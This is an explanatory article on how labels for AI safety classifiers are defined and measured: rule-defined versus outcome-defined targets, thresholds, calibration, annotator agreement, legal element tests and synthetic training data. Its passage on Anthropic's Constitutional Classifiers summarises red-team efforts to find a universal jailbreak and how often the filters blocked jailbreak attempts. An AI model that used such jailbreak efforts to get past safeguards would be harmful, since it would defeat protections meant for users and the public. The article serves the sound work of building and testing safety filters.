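# Rule-defined and outcome-defined labels in AI safety classifiers

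## Two ways to define what a safety classifier should predict

A safety classifier is a model that scores content or an action so that a system can allow it, block it or hold it for review. Social networks use these models on posts, banks use them on payments, and AI companies use them on people's messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Chatbot filters often treat classifying messages and classifying replies as separate tasks. Meta's Llama Guard, one of the filters that *ExpGuard* (2026) describes, scores both, while WildGuard detects malicious requests, unsafe responses and refusals.

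The builder of a classifier has to choose its target, the quantity the model learns to predict. A *rule-defined target* is true when the item breaks a written policy or falls in a legal category. An *outcome-defined target* is true when a specified event follows, such as a financial loss. The two targets can differ for the same item, even though people usually write rules with outcomes in mind. For example, a seller can break a marketplace's payment rule and still deliver exactly what the buyer ordered, and a swindler can cheat buyers without breaking any of the marketplace's rules.

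### From labelled examples to a decision

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build a safety classifier. Developers collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, label them under a policy they have already written, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The model never receives the policy text, so it learns whatever shared features distinguish the examples labelled unsafe from the rest. If the labels record something slightly different from what the policy writers cared about, the model learns that instead. A policy-conditioned classifier, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, receives the written policy as part of its input each time it runs.

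What comes out is usually a number between 0 and 1. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a fairly small classifier that takes a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", together with the content to check. The model computes one raw value for the answer "yes" and another for "no", and turns them into a score:

score = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

The score is 0.5 when the values are equal and 0.73 when the value for "yes" is higher by 1. Shieldstral then applies a threshold of 0.5 to turn the score into a verdict.

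Developers choose the threshold separately from the model, and 0.5 is often a bad choice. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in its machine-learning course, gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while 0.95 sends only the first. The higher threshold makes more sense if losing a legitimate email is worse than seeing some spam, or if spam is very rare.

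A system can also use more than one threshold. The filter in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), built for Bangla-language models, computes the probability that a prompt is unsafe and an uncertainty score (one minus the probability of the most likely class). It refuses the prompt if the unsafe probability is at least 0.43. If not, it sends the prompt to review when the uncertainty is at least 0.45, and otherwise lets it through. The developers chose these values using 348 examples outside the training set. They also kept a second setting, with refusal at 0.35, for uses where catching more unsafe prompts matters more. With the same model, the filter refuses a prompt with an unsafe probability of 0.40 only under the second setting.

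### Rules, outcomes and opinions

A content moderation classifier might predict whether a post breaches the platform's hateful-conduct policy (a rule-defined target) or whether users who see the post report distress (an outcome-defined target). In finance, a bank can predict whether a transaction meets the criteria for a suspicious-transaction report, or whether investigators later prove money laundering. A filter around an AI model can predict whether a request seeks dangerous help, or whether the model produces a harmful answer.

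*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains why intent labels and outcome labels can differ. Harmful intent is a property of the prompt, so it stays the same whichever model receives the prompt. Whether a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) succeeds also depends on the model under attack, how that model selects its words, and the judge deciding what counts as harmful. One prompt can therefore have a single intent label and several different outcome labels.

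Developers have built AI filters on both kinds of target. The AI company Anthropic uses a rule-defined target for its Constitutional Classifiers. It starts with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless categories, uses the list to generate synthetic prompts and replies, and trains filters on them to flag content in the harmful categories. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an outcome-defined target. It stops a model a few tokens (word fragments) into its answer and samples 16 continuations from that point. A judge model, a language model that assigns labels, marks each finished answer safe or unsafe. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the target for that point is 4/16, or 0.25. The filter learns to predict this fraction from the probabilities behind the first few tokens, early enough to stop the answer.

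That outcome still depends on a rule, because the judge needs some criterion for "unsafe". The target is outcome-defined because the event comes after the item the classifier scores. For a filter that reads finished answers, the label "this answer is harmful" describes the text being scored, so the target is rule-defined. For a filter that reads only the prompt or the opening of an answer, the same label describes something that hasn't happened yet, so the target is outcome-defined.

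An opinion label records an annotator's personal view of an item. It is neither rule-defined nor outcome-defined, because the annotator has no rule to apply and no later event to check. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, asked one group of annotators "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and another "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" The second group also received detailed guidelines. Answers to the first question work well as a survey of what people believe, but they are a poor basis for a filter that has to enforce one policy, because two annotators can give opposite answers and both report their feelings accurately.

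In practice, researchers combine different kinds of label. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combined seven widely used safety test sets into a single flag-or-don't-flag task. In one set, "flag" means that the prompt is harmful; in another, that an action is immoral; and in a third, that human raters gave a statement at least 4 out of 5 for toxicity. Hu acknowledges these differences and reports each set separately. All seven sets label the text itself rather than anything that happened to anyone afterwards.

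Even a well-defined target may not measure what its designers want to know. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the outcome that decision-makers care about from the proxy, the observable label that a model predicts in its place. For example, a model may predict the cost of care when a hospital cares about medical need, or re-arrest when a court cares about reoffending. Both rule-defined and outcome-defined labels can be proxies.

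### A marketplace's scam filter

Suppose an online marketplace wants a classifier that catches scam messages. It cannot observe "scam" directly, so it needs a label that it can observe, and it has two candidates. The rule label is "asks the buyer to pay outside the platform", which the marketplace's terms forbid because its refund scheme does not cover such payments. The outcome label is "the recipient lost money within 30 days". Here is an invented sample of 1,000 messages:

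| | Recipient lost money | No loss | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asks for payment outside the platform | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Does not ask | 5 | 895 | 900 |
| **Total** | **15** | **985** | **1,000** |

The 90 messages in the top row that led to no loss include some from honest sellers avoiding a fee and some from swindlers whose targets got suspicious and walked away. The 5 losses in the second row might come from sellers who took payment through the proper channel and mailed an empty box. Neither label quite matches "scam", because the rule-defined label misses the empty boxes and the outcome-defined label misses every failed attempt. The table also assumes that the marketplace delivered all 1,000 messages and learned of every loss, but a working filter would block some of the messages.

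The marketplace could train two classifiers using the same model and the same texts, one to flag the 100 rule-breaking messages and the other to flag the 15 that led to losses. If both flagged roughly the same messages, the marketplace could use whichever label was easier to collect. Otherwise, the choice of label would matter as much as the choice of model, and would probably be harder to undo.

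### The basic measures

Every measure of how well a classifier performs is relative to a target. A filter trained on the rule label might flag 120 of the 1,000 messages, of which 80 do ask for outside payment. The other 40 are *false positives*, which the filter flagged even though they do not break the rule. The 20 rule-breaking messages it missed are *false negatives*. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, here 80 of 120, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of positives that the filter catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. If the marketplace raises the threshold so that the filter flags only 60 messages, 55 of them correctly, precision rises to 92% and recall falls to 55%.

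Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model tends to flag benign items or miss harmful ones. Hu tested general-purpose models and dedicated safety filters on about 200 items from each of the seven test sets, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B, used as a moderator, flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

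The *base rate* is the share of positives among all items. For the marketplace it is 10% under the rule label and 1.5% under the loss label, so a filter that flags nothing is 90% accurate on the first and 98.5% accurate on the second. Precision also depends on the base rate. On Hu's half-and-half items, OLMo's error rates give a precision of about 82%. If the same error rates held on 1,000 marketplace messages, the model would catch 46 of the 100 positives under the rule label and wrongly flag 88 other messages, for a precision of 34%. Under the loss label, it would catch about 7 of the 15 positives and wrongly flag about 97 other messages, for a precision of around 7%. Precision falls because positives are rarer, even though the model's error rates are the same, so precision on a balanced test set is a poor estimate of precision in a deployment where harm is rare.

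*AUROC* measures ranking and needs no threshold. Google's *Classification* defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Under the rule label, the marketplace has 100 positives and 900 negatives, which make 90,000 pairs. An AUROC of 0.9 means that the rule-breaking message scores higher in 81,000 of them, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the classifier tends to rank negatives above positives, and reversing its ranking would turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. The same scores can give an AUROC above 0.5 for one target and below 0.5 for another, as Luo and colleagues found with harmful intent and harmful answers.

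*Calibration* is how well the scores work as probabilities. If a filter gives 200 messages a score of 0.3, about 60 of them should turn out positive. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) computes it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. The same method works on risk scores. Suppose 900 messages average a score of 0.05 and 5% of them break the rule, while another 100 average 0.90 and only 55% do. The gaps are 0 and 0.35, so the error is 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035. That looks small, even though the filter is badly overconfident about the messages it would block.

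Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged but makes calibrated probabilities wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers in its comparison, yet their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of the paper's own model. Miscalibration can be easy to correct. Hu fitted a single correction factor for each of six general-purpose models and cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. But a correction like this always calibrates scores for a particular target. Calibrated scores must average to the target's base rate, which is 0.10 for the marketplace's rule and 0.015 for its losses, so no set of scores can be calibrated for both.

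The last measure concerns the labels and not the model. *Kappa* is the agreement between annotators after subtracting what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each marked 100 of the 1,000 messages as rule-breaking at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), mostly on messages that neither marked. If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. Similar raw agreement can produce quite different kappas. In a guide to the statistic for laboratory researchers, McHugh gives one example where 94% agreement yields a kappa of 0.85 and another where 94.2% yields only 0.555. McHugh also warns that the chance correction assumes a kind of independent guessing that trained raters may not do, and recommends reporting both kappa and raw agreement.

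Annotators have little room to disagree about some outcomes, such as whether a patient with sepsis survived (McHugh's example), but much more room to disagree about whether a post is hateful. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 20 annotators who gave their personal feelings about 200 Twitter posts agreed 73.9% of the time (kappa 0.20). Another 20, who used detailed guidelines to answer whether the posts met the criteria for hate speech, agreed 93.7% of the time (kappa 0.78). A third group answered the same criteria question with only a short definition of hate speech, and had a kappa of 0.15. Asking about criteria did not increase agreement by itself, and people without detailed guidelines seem to have fallen back on their own opinions.

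## Turning a written rule into labels

Turning a written policy into a labelled example takes three steps. First, someone drafts an annotation guideline, which turns the policy into questions a labeller can answer about a single item. Then annotators or a judge model answer those questions. Finally, the developers merge the answers into one label, by majority vote or a logical formula.

Even a rule as simple as the marketplace's, "asks the buyer to pay outside the platform", needs a guideline for unclear messages. Without one, each annotator will decide alone how to label them. "Cash on collection is fine too" offers outside payment without quite asking for it. "Customs may charge you €12 at the door" mentions an outside payment, but the money goes to the state, not the seller. A buyer who writes "The last seller told me to use a bank transfer, is that normal?" is only reporting someone else's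 request. Annotators can't label "Same arrangement as last time?" without seeing the earlier messages.

### Writing the guideline

Two developers can use nearly the same name for a category and define it differently. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) sets out several definitions of content about crime. OpenAI's covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts. The definition in AEGIS, a safety taxonomy from Nvidia, also covers confessions. Someone who writes "I stole a jacket last year" has confessed to a crime but hasn't advised anyone on how to commit one, so the message is positive under AEGIS and negative under OpenAI's definition.

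Guidelines also have to separate the different things that a word like "unsafe" can mean. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), annotators answer one question about harmful intent or endorsement and another about whether the text contains practical steps that a reader could copy. Both questions exempt text that only reports, condemns or jokes about harmful behaviour. A person who asks how to poison a neighbour shows harmful intent but supplies no method, so the request is unsafe on intent and safe on instructions. The exceptions also require some judgement, because joking is safe only "without clear harmful intent" and an annotator has to decide what counts as clear.

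Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, measured how much the extra detail helps a judge model. Their system starts from a one-sentence definition of a category and searches the web for edge cases. It turns what it finds into short rules, each pairing a condition with a decision, then removes duplicates and conflicts and sorts the rest into sections. The researchers gave two small judge models either the definition or the longer policy and compared their F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Across five categories of a public OpenAI test set, the longer policy raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 with one judge and from 0.810 to 0.831 with the other. Prompts with six labelled examples did worse than the definition alone.

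Those gains are modest, perhaps because the judges could already identify violence or self-harm fairly well. Expert-written definitions helped more with company rules. On an in-house set of advertisements, a judge scored 0.55 on financial claims with the one-sentence definition, 0.60 with the web-researched version, and 0.83 with the full section that experts had written. Wu and colleagues attribute the web-researched version's lower score to the company's own compliance wording and disclaimer requirements, which are hard to find on the open web.

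### Missing context and the purpose of a rule

Even with a detailed guideline, annotators can't decide some items. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) let law students answer "Unclear" when a post contained hateful or ambiguous language but its meaning depended on context they did not have. At least three students labelled each post, and the majority decided. In the first round of 488 posts, 22 were labelled as violations and 28 as unclear. If the students had been forced to choose "yes" or "no" for those 28 posts, the number of violations could have been anywhere from 22 to 50, depending on the students' habits.

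Sometimes a rule is hard to apply even when all the context is available. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) describe a restaurant that bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man who brings a well-trained guide dog breaks the letter of the rule but does nothing it was meant to prevent. A man who brings a naughty monkey causes the kind of disturbance the rule was meant to prevent without breaking its letter. The researchers showed cases like these to 115 people and four language models, and asked how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule. The other scenarios concerned vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals.

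Both the wording and the purpose affected the answers of people and of all four models. The original scenarios were already online, so the models might have been repeating published results. To test this, the researchers wrote new versions that went online only after the models' training data ended, and both effects remained. People and all four models gave the wording slightly less weight in the new versions than in the old ones, a shift the models are unlikely to have memorised.

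But the models' answers varied less than people's. The standard deviation of answers to the same case was 1.16 points on the rating scale for people, 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o, even after the researchers had adjusted each model's randomness setting to match people as closely as possible. A developer who runs a judge model 20 times on the guide dog case may get 20 similar answers and conclude that the case is easy, even though 20 people would have disagreed about it.

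The customs charge raises the same problem for the marketplace. An annotator who follows the rule's wording could mark the message as a violation, while one who considers the rule's purpose probably wouldn't. Guideline writers can tell annotators to follow the wording and send odd cases to a supervisor, or they can explain the purpose and let annotators apply it. If they do neither, some labels will follow the wording and others the purpose.

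### Asking about facts or about violations

One way to limit annotators' discretion is to ask them only about facts and have a computer apply the rule. If a dress code forbids short skirts, annotators can record whether a skirt is short, and a program can determine whether the outfit breaks the dress code. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that this method produces different labels from asking annotators directly whether the rule was broken.

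They invented four codes, each with three features, and any one feature was enough to break the code:

| Code | Features that break it | Extra violations from fact labels |
|---|---|---:|
| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 points |
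| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; poorly groomed; appears aggressive | 15–20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about sensitive personal characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. In the fact condition, labellers answered yes or no for each of the three features without seeing the code. The researchers then applied the code themselves, counting an item as a violation for a labeller who answered "yes" to any feature. In the violation condition, different people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

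Fact labels produced more violations under all four codes, measured by the average percentage of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation. The difference already appeared in the individual features, as people were less likely to mark 11 of the 12 as present when they knew they were judging a violation. The two kinds of label differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. They differed for 63% of disputed meals, where at least 20% of the fact labels went against the majority.

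One possible explanation is that people who have read a dress code know they are judging office clothes, and "high skin exposure" means something different at an office than at a party. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third condition, in which people answered the factual questions after learning the setting, for example that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school. Their answers still differed from the violation labels on average under every code. For meals and dogs, the added context did not significantly change the fact labels. Asking about "compliance" instead of violation also made no significant difference, nor did asking about the features before the verdict.

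Their own explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt. Calling a borderline skirt short when describing a photo is at worst a small mistake, but ruling that someone broke the dress code could get them into trouble, so people want to be surer. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The gap also doesn't obviously grow with the stakes, since it was large for school meals, where a mistaken ruling seems to do little harm, and small for clothing.

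The structure of the codes probably made the gaps larger. Suppose people mark each of three unrelated features 10% of the time when they are thinking about a violation and 12% of the time when they are only describing. Under an any-of-three rule, the share of cases labeled violations rises from 27% to 32%, so a 2-point difference per feature becomes a 5-point difference in the label. Under a rule that requires all three features, almost no cases would be labeled violations either way.

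The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items, counting the violation labels as correct. The classifiers trained on fact labels were less accurate and flagged too many items. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching from fact labels to violation labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the fact labels improved it by 2.1%. The results for comments were noisy, and the accuracy gap was not significant in every test.

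These numbers may not hold for a working filter, for several reasons. The labellers were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada. The researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so borderline cases were probably more common than in ordinary traffic. They kept the rules short and avoided anything that required expert knowledge or guessing someone's intentions. The classifiers (ResNet-50 for images, ALBERT and BERT for text) are small and old by current standards, though a more capable model trained on the same fact labels would presumably reproduce the same excess of violations.

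"Less accurate" also depends on which labels count as correct. A company that wants labels to match its staff's verdicts should collect violation labels. A company that thinks its staff are too lenient might prefer the stricter fact labels, and Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to establish the facts or the verdict first. The two kinds of label are easy to confuse. By Balagopalan and colleagues' definition, even the criteria question in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues collected fact labels, because annotators decided whether a post was hate speech, not whether it broke a platform's rules.

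### Legal categories as tests with several elements

Lawyers break rules into parts all the time. A criminal offence usually has several elements, and a court must find every required element before it can convict. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, did this with the European Union's minimum standard for criminal hate speech, which covers public incitement to hatred or violence against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Leaving out some detail, their test is:

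punishable = (protected group OR individual attacked as a member of one) AND (incites hatred OR incites violence)

A post calling for left-wingers to be shot incites violence, but it is not punishable under the European minimum standard because political opinion is not on the list of protected characteristics. An attack on "refugees" in general is not punishable either, because the term doesn't refer to a particular nationality or ethnic group. German law also protects "sections of the population", which can include refugees. The same post can therefore need different labels in different countries.

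The researchers first checked whether people without legal training could use such a test. They wanted public prosecutors to provide the reference answers, but German prosecutors must investigate every punishable post they see, so volunteers made up 156 unpublished posts. Laypeople agreed poorly when they read the statute and decided whether a post was punishable. They agreed better with each other and with the prosecutors when they answered the smaller questions and a formula produced the verdict from their answers.

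The comparison here uses a different standard from the one in Balagopalan and colleagues' study, which seemed to find the opposite. Their participants could apply a short dress code without help, and the researchers took those direct verdicts as the standard. A layperson's direct reading of a criminal statute is a poor standard, so it makes more sense there to ask which method comes closer to the prosecutors' judgments.

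Breaking the law into questions did not remove the disagreement. Zufall and colleagues later labeled about 1,000 German posts, with two paid laypeople answering the questions for every post. Kappa between the two was 0.53 on whether a post had a protected target and 0.56 on whether it contained incitement, but only 0.33 on the final label, which requires both. On incitement to hatred alone, it was 0.11. A formula computed the final label from the same answers, so every disagreement about it must come from a disagreement about an element. This weakens the researchers' explanation that people agree on the facts and disagree on the interpretation. Also, only 40 posts in the final dataset were punishable, and a few differences can change kappa a lot when positives are rare.

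Researchers who apply legal definitions tend to find few violations. Of 425 tweets that an earlier project had labelled as abusive or insulting, under 1% were punishable. Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues found something similar with eleven definitions taken from Canadian criminal law, Canadian human rights codes and the policies of five social media platforms. Most of these definitions describe similar behaviour and differ mainly in whom they protect, with some covering veterans or people with a serious disease. The researchers had law students relabel 30 posts from two datasets of subtle prejudice. The students found no violations, although the original labels classed 16 of the posts as hate speech. One post questioned lending money to "someone who can be deported at will", which the researchers considered discriminatory but not hate speech in the legal sense. To get enough positive examples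 for training, the researchers had the students edit harmless posts until they met one of the definitions.

Classifiers are hard to train on the final legal label because positive examples are rare. When Zufall and colleagues trained one directly on "punishable", it had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.28. When they trained separate models for the target and the conduct and combined the outputs with the formula, precision was 0.41 and recall was 0.43. The combined system caught more of the punishable posts but also wrongly flagged more posts, so its F1 was only slightly higher (0.42, compared with 0.39 for the direct classifier).

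Judge models have made it possible to skip that training. von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested this on the German offence of incitement to hatred, using the posts that Zufall and colleagues had labelled. The German offence requires an attack on a protected target, and the statement must also be "suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace". A language model answered yes or no for one element at a time, with notes drawn from court decisions and legal commentaries, and a program combined the answers. For comparison, von Cossel gave the same models one long prompt that contained the definitions and explained the logic in words, and also a short prompt with no legal notes. The table gives precision and then recall for four of the six models:

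| Model | Element by element | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

With a single prompt, the models seem to have labelled offensiveness more than illegality. For instance, most flagged Holocaust denial, which German law punishes under a different subsection from the one in the test. Judging each element of the offence separately fixed much of this, but GPT-5 mini then missed 86% of the violations. When a formula requires every element, missing one means missing the violation. If a judge recognises each of three required elements 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will catch only 73% of the violations.

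The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the element-by-element method. A similar formula produced the reference labels from laypeople's answers about 15 elements, which favoured a system built the same way, and the labels excluded the 132 posts on which the laypeople disagreed. On 102 posts that a legal expert had labelled, GPT-4o's precision was also higher element by element (0.62) than with the long prompt (0.29), but only nine of those posts were violations. Von Cossel works for the Rulemapping Group, and the tests used a commercial version of the method.

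### Elements that the text does not settle

Intent is the clearest example of an element that an annotator cannot determine from the text. The European standard covers only intentional conduct, and German courts require that a statement be "subjectively intended" to stir up hatred as well as capable of it. An annotator with a single post can only guess at intent from the wording. Irony and sarcasm make the guess harder, and Zufall and colleagues suggest resolving such cases in the poster's favour, as a criminal court would. Labels made this way are closer to a judgment that the post would be punishable if it was intended to stir up hatred than to a finding of guilt.

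Other elements depend on facts about the world. One post in the German data called for ethnic Germans to be wiped out and replaced. In von Cossel's analysis, the post calls for violence against a protected target but is not suited to disturbing the public peace, because a majority group does not face a realistic threat of exclusion. The same words about a small minority could be a crime. Defamation can also depend on whether a claim is true. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) tests prompts that give a language model legal information about the German defamation offences. One of these, § 187 of the criminal code, requires that the claim is false and that the person making it knows this, but the post may not show either.

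The place of publication can settle an element of the rule for every item. Zufall and colleagues did not ask annotators whether the incitement was public, because a public social media post always is. Private messages would need a different guideline. Annotators can use account records, earlier messages or a fact-check to decide other elements that the text leaves open, but the classifier then needs the same information. Otherwise it has to predict labels that depend on evidence it doesn't have.

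### Generating examples from a specification

Developers can also start with a label and have a language model write an example to fit it. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers this way. In an example constitution about chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The harmless categories include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Including harmless categories matters because a classifier trained only on harmful chemistry may learn to block chemistry in general.

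To generate examples, developers start with a "helpful-only" model, which they have trained to be useful but not to refuse. It writes requests across all the categories, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise be harmless text labeled as harmful. The developers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the remaining ones and by applying known jailbreak techniques to them. These changes are supposed to preserve the meaning, so each new example keeps the original's label. A model also invents new attacks, and the developers add ordinary harmless text collected from contractors.

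The filter on replies has to work while the guarded model is still writing. Each synthetic reply has one label, and training applies it to every prefix of the reply, from the first token alone to the full text. If a harmful reply begins with a polite greeting, the greeting is labeled harmful too. The filter learns to estimate from each prefix whether the whole reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once the filter's score passes a threshold.

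This method moves the discretion from annotators to the model that writes the examples. If "scaling up production" is vague, the model's examples determine what the phrase covers, and there are no conflicting annotator answers to reveal the problem. Developers can still inspect the examples, and they can change the categories and generate a new set much faster than they could retrain a team of annotators.

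Anthropic's published tests measured how well the finished filters worked, and they give little direct evidence of how often the synthetic labels were right. In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get a guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though some extracted harmful information. Those early filters also refused far too many requests. Anthropic then trained new filters on a chemical-weapons constitution and tested them automatically. The model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the filters and 14% without them. The filters raised refusals on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the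 computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Examples of a written category are most useful near its boundary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor uses to extend its filter to new kinds of harm. People supply a description of the new category and at least 30 examples, and language models write about 4,000 more, half of them harmless. For a category such as help with gambling, the harmless examples are all about gambling too, such as requests for material that discourages it. If they were about unrelated topics, the filter could score well by flagging every mention of gambling.

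Such pairs are easy to mislabel because only the request separates them, so the system checks each label before training. It turns the category description into a specific test, such as whether a text teaches gambling or discusses it academically, and sends back any example that fails. A model also does the checking, using the same description and examples as the models that wrote the data. If the people who wrote the description left something out, the writing and checking models are both likely to miss it.

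## Turning an observed outcome into labels

An event such as a lost payment can't serve as a label until someone links it to a message. To use "the recipient lost money within 30 days" as a label, the marketplace must decide what counts as a loss, how long to wait for one, whose report of it to accept, and which message to attribute it to.

### Event, time window, reporter and attribution

A buyer who paid €200 and received nothing has lost money. Another buyer received a worn jacket that the seller had described as new, and the size of that loss is debatable. A third got the full €200 back from the bank, so the fraud succeeded but the buyer lost nothing. The marketplace therefore needs a written guideline for outcome labels too, covering how to treat each of these cases.

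A longer time window catches more losses but delays the labels. Suppose that, of 100 eventual losses, 80 come to light within 30 days and 95 within 90. A 30-day window records 20 of the harmful messages as harmless. A 90-day window cuts that to 5, but the marketplace must wait three months before training on a message, and swindlers may have changed tactics by then. One study can need different windows for different outcomes. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, counted a heart patient as treated if doctors placed a stent or performed a bypass within 10 days, but allowed 30 days for deaths and other major cardiac events.

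Different reporters also produce different labels. The Singaporean bank OCBC looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank built a training set from police orders to seize customers' funds and the verdicts of its own investigators. These sources gave 1,680 mules and 496 cleared customers. A seizure order records a police suspicion that the funds are criminal, and a verdict records the bank's own judgement, so neither amounts to a conviction. The marketplace would probably rely on reports from victims, and some victims never report a loss, which adds label noise.

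Attribution is harder when many items precede one event. A buyer may exchange a dozen messages with a swindler before paying, and the marketplace could label all of them, only the one with the bank details, or the swindler's whole account. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, faced this problem with claims at Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer. They labelled a claim as laundering only if the insurer had refused it and reported the customer to the authorities because of it. They dropped customers reported for other reasons, because those customers' ordinary claims showed no sign of laundering, but labelling them legitimate would have put suspected launderers among the normal cases.

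### The outcome, its proxy and the decision

Guerdan and colleagues set out these problems in a causal diagram. It contains the outcome of interest (Y*), its proxy (Y), the decision (D), the features the model receives (X), and information available to human decision-makers but not to the model (Z). The decision affects both the outcome and the proxy, and can move them in different directions. For example, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can improve their health (Y*) while raising the cost of care (Y). Using cost as a proxy for ill health would then make successful treatment look like a sign of ill health.

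The diagram yields five sources of bias, shown here with examples from the marketplace:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the outcome of interest | Swindles that fail leave no loss to record |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | A warning banner stops some buyers from paying |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | Nobody loses money to a message they never received |
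| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on features of the case, so some kinds are scarce in the data | The filter blocks nearly every message about gift cards |
| Confounding | Something outside the recorded data affected both the decision and the outcome | Staff release a message after phoning the seller and keep no record of the call |

When the decision cannot affect the target, the only problem that arises is measurement error. Guerdan and colleagues put labels from human annotation in this group, which gives rule-defined targets an advantage. A message contains a request for outside payment whether or not the filter blocks it, and an annotator can check a blocked message as easily as a delivered one. But no one can observe whether the recipient of a blocked message would have lost money, because the block prevented any loss.

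Guerdan and colleagues also separate two steps that developers often merge. A measurement model links the proxy to the outcome of interest, and a prediction model then learns to predict the proxy. Testing on held-out data checks only the prediction model. If the marketplace treats reported losses as equal to scams, a test against reported losses cannot reveal that the two differ.

One recommended check for the first step is to train on one proxy and test on others. The marketplace could train a model on reported losses, then see whether its scores also predict reversed card payments and police complaints. Another check is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which you imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what would still worry you. A perfect predictor of reported losses would still let through every scam that the victim doesn't report.

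### What blocking does to the data

Suppose the marketplace's filter gives 200 messages a high risk score and 30% of them would cause a loss if delivered. The filter blocks 180 and delivers the other 20, chosen at random. Recipients of those 20 report 6 losses.

If the marketplace records every blocked message as harmless, it counts 6 losses in 200 messages, or 3%. If it uses only the delivered messages, it counts 6 in 20, or 30%, which is the correct rate. The first method labels blocked messages harmless even though the filter may have prevented the harm. A classifier trained on the first set of labels will give such messages low scores, the marketplace will start delivering them, and losses will rise until the next round of training.

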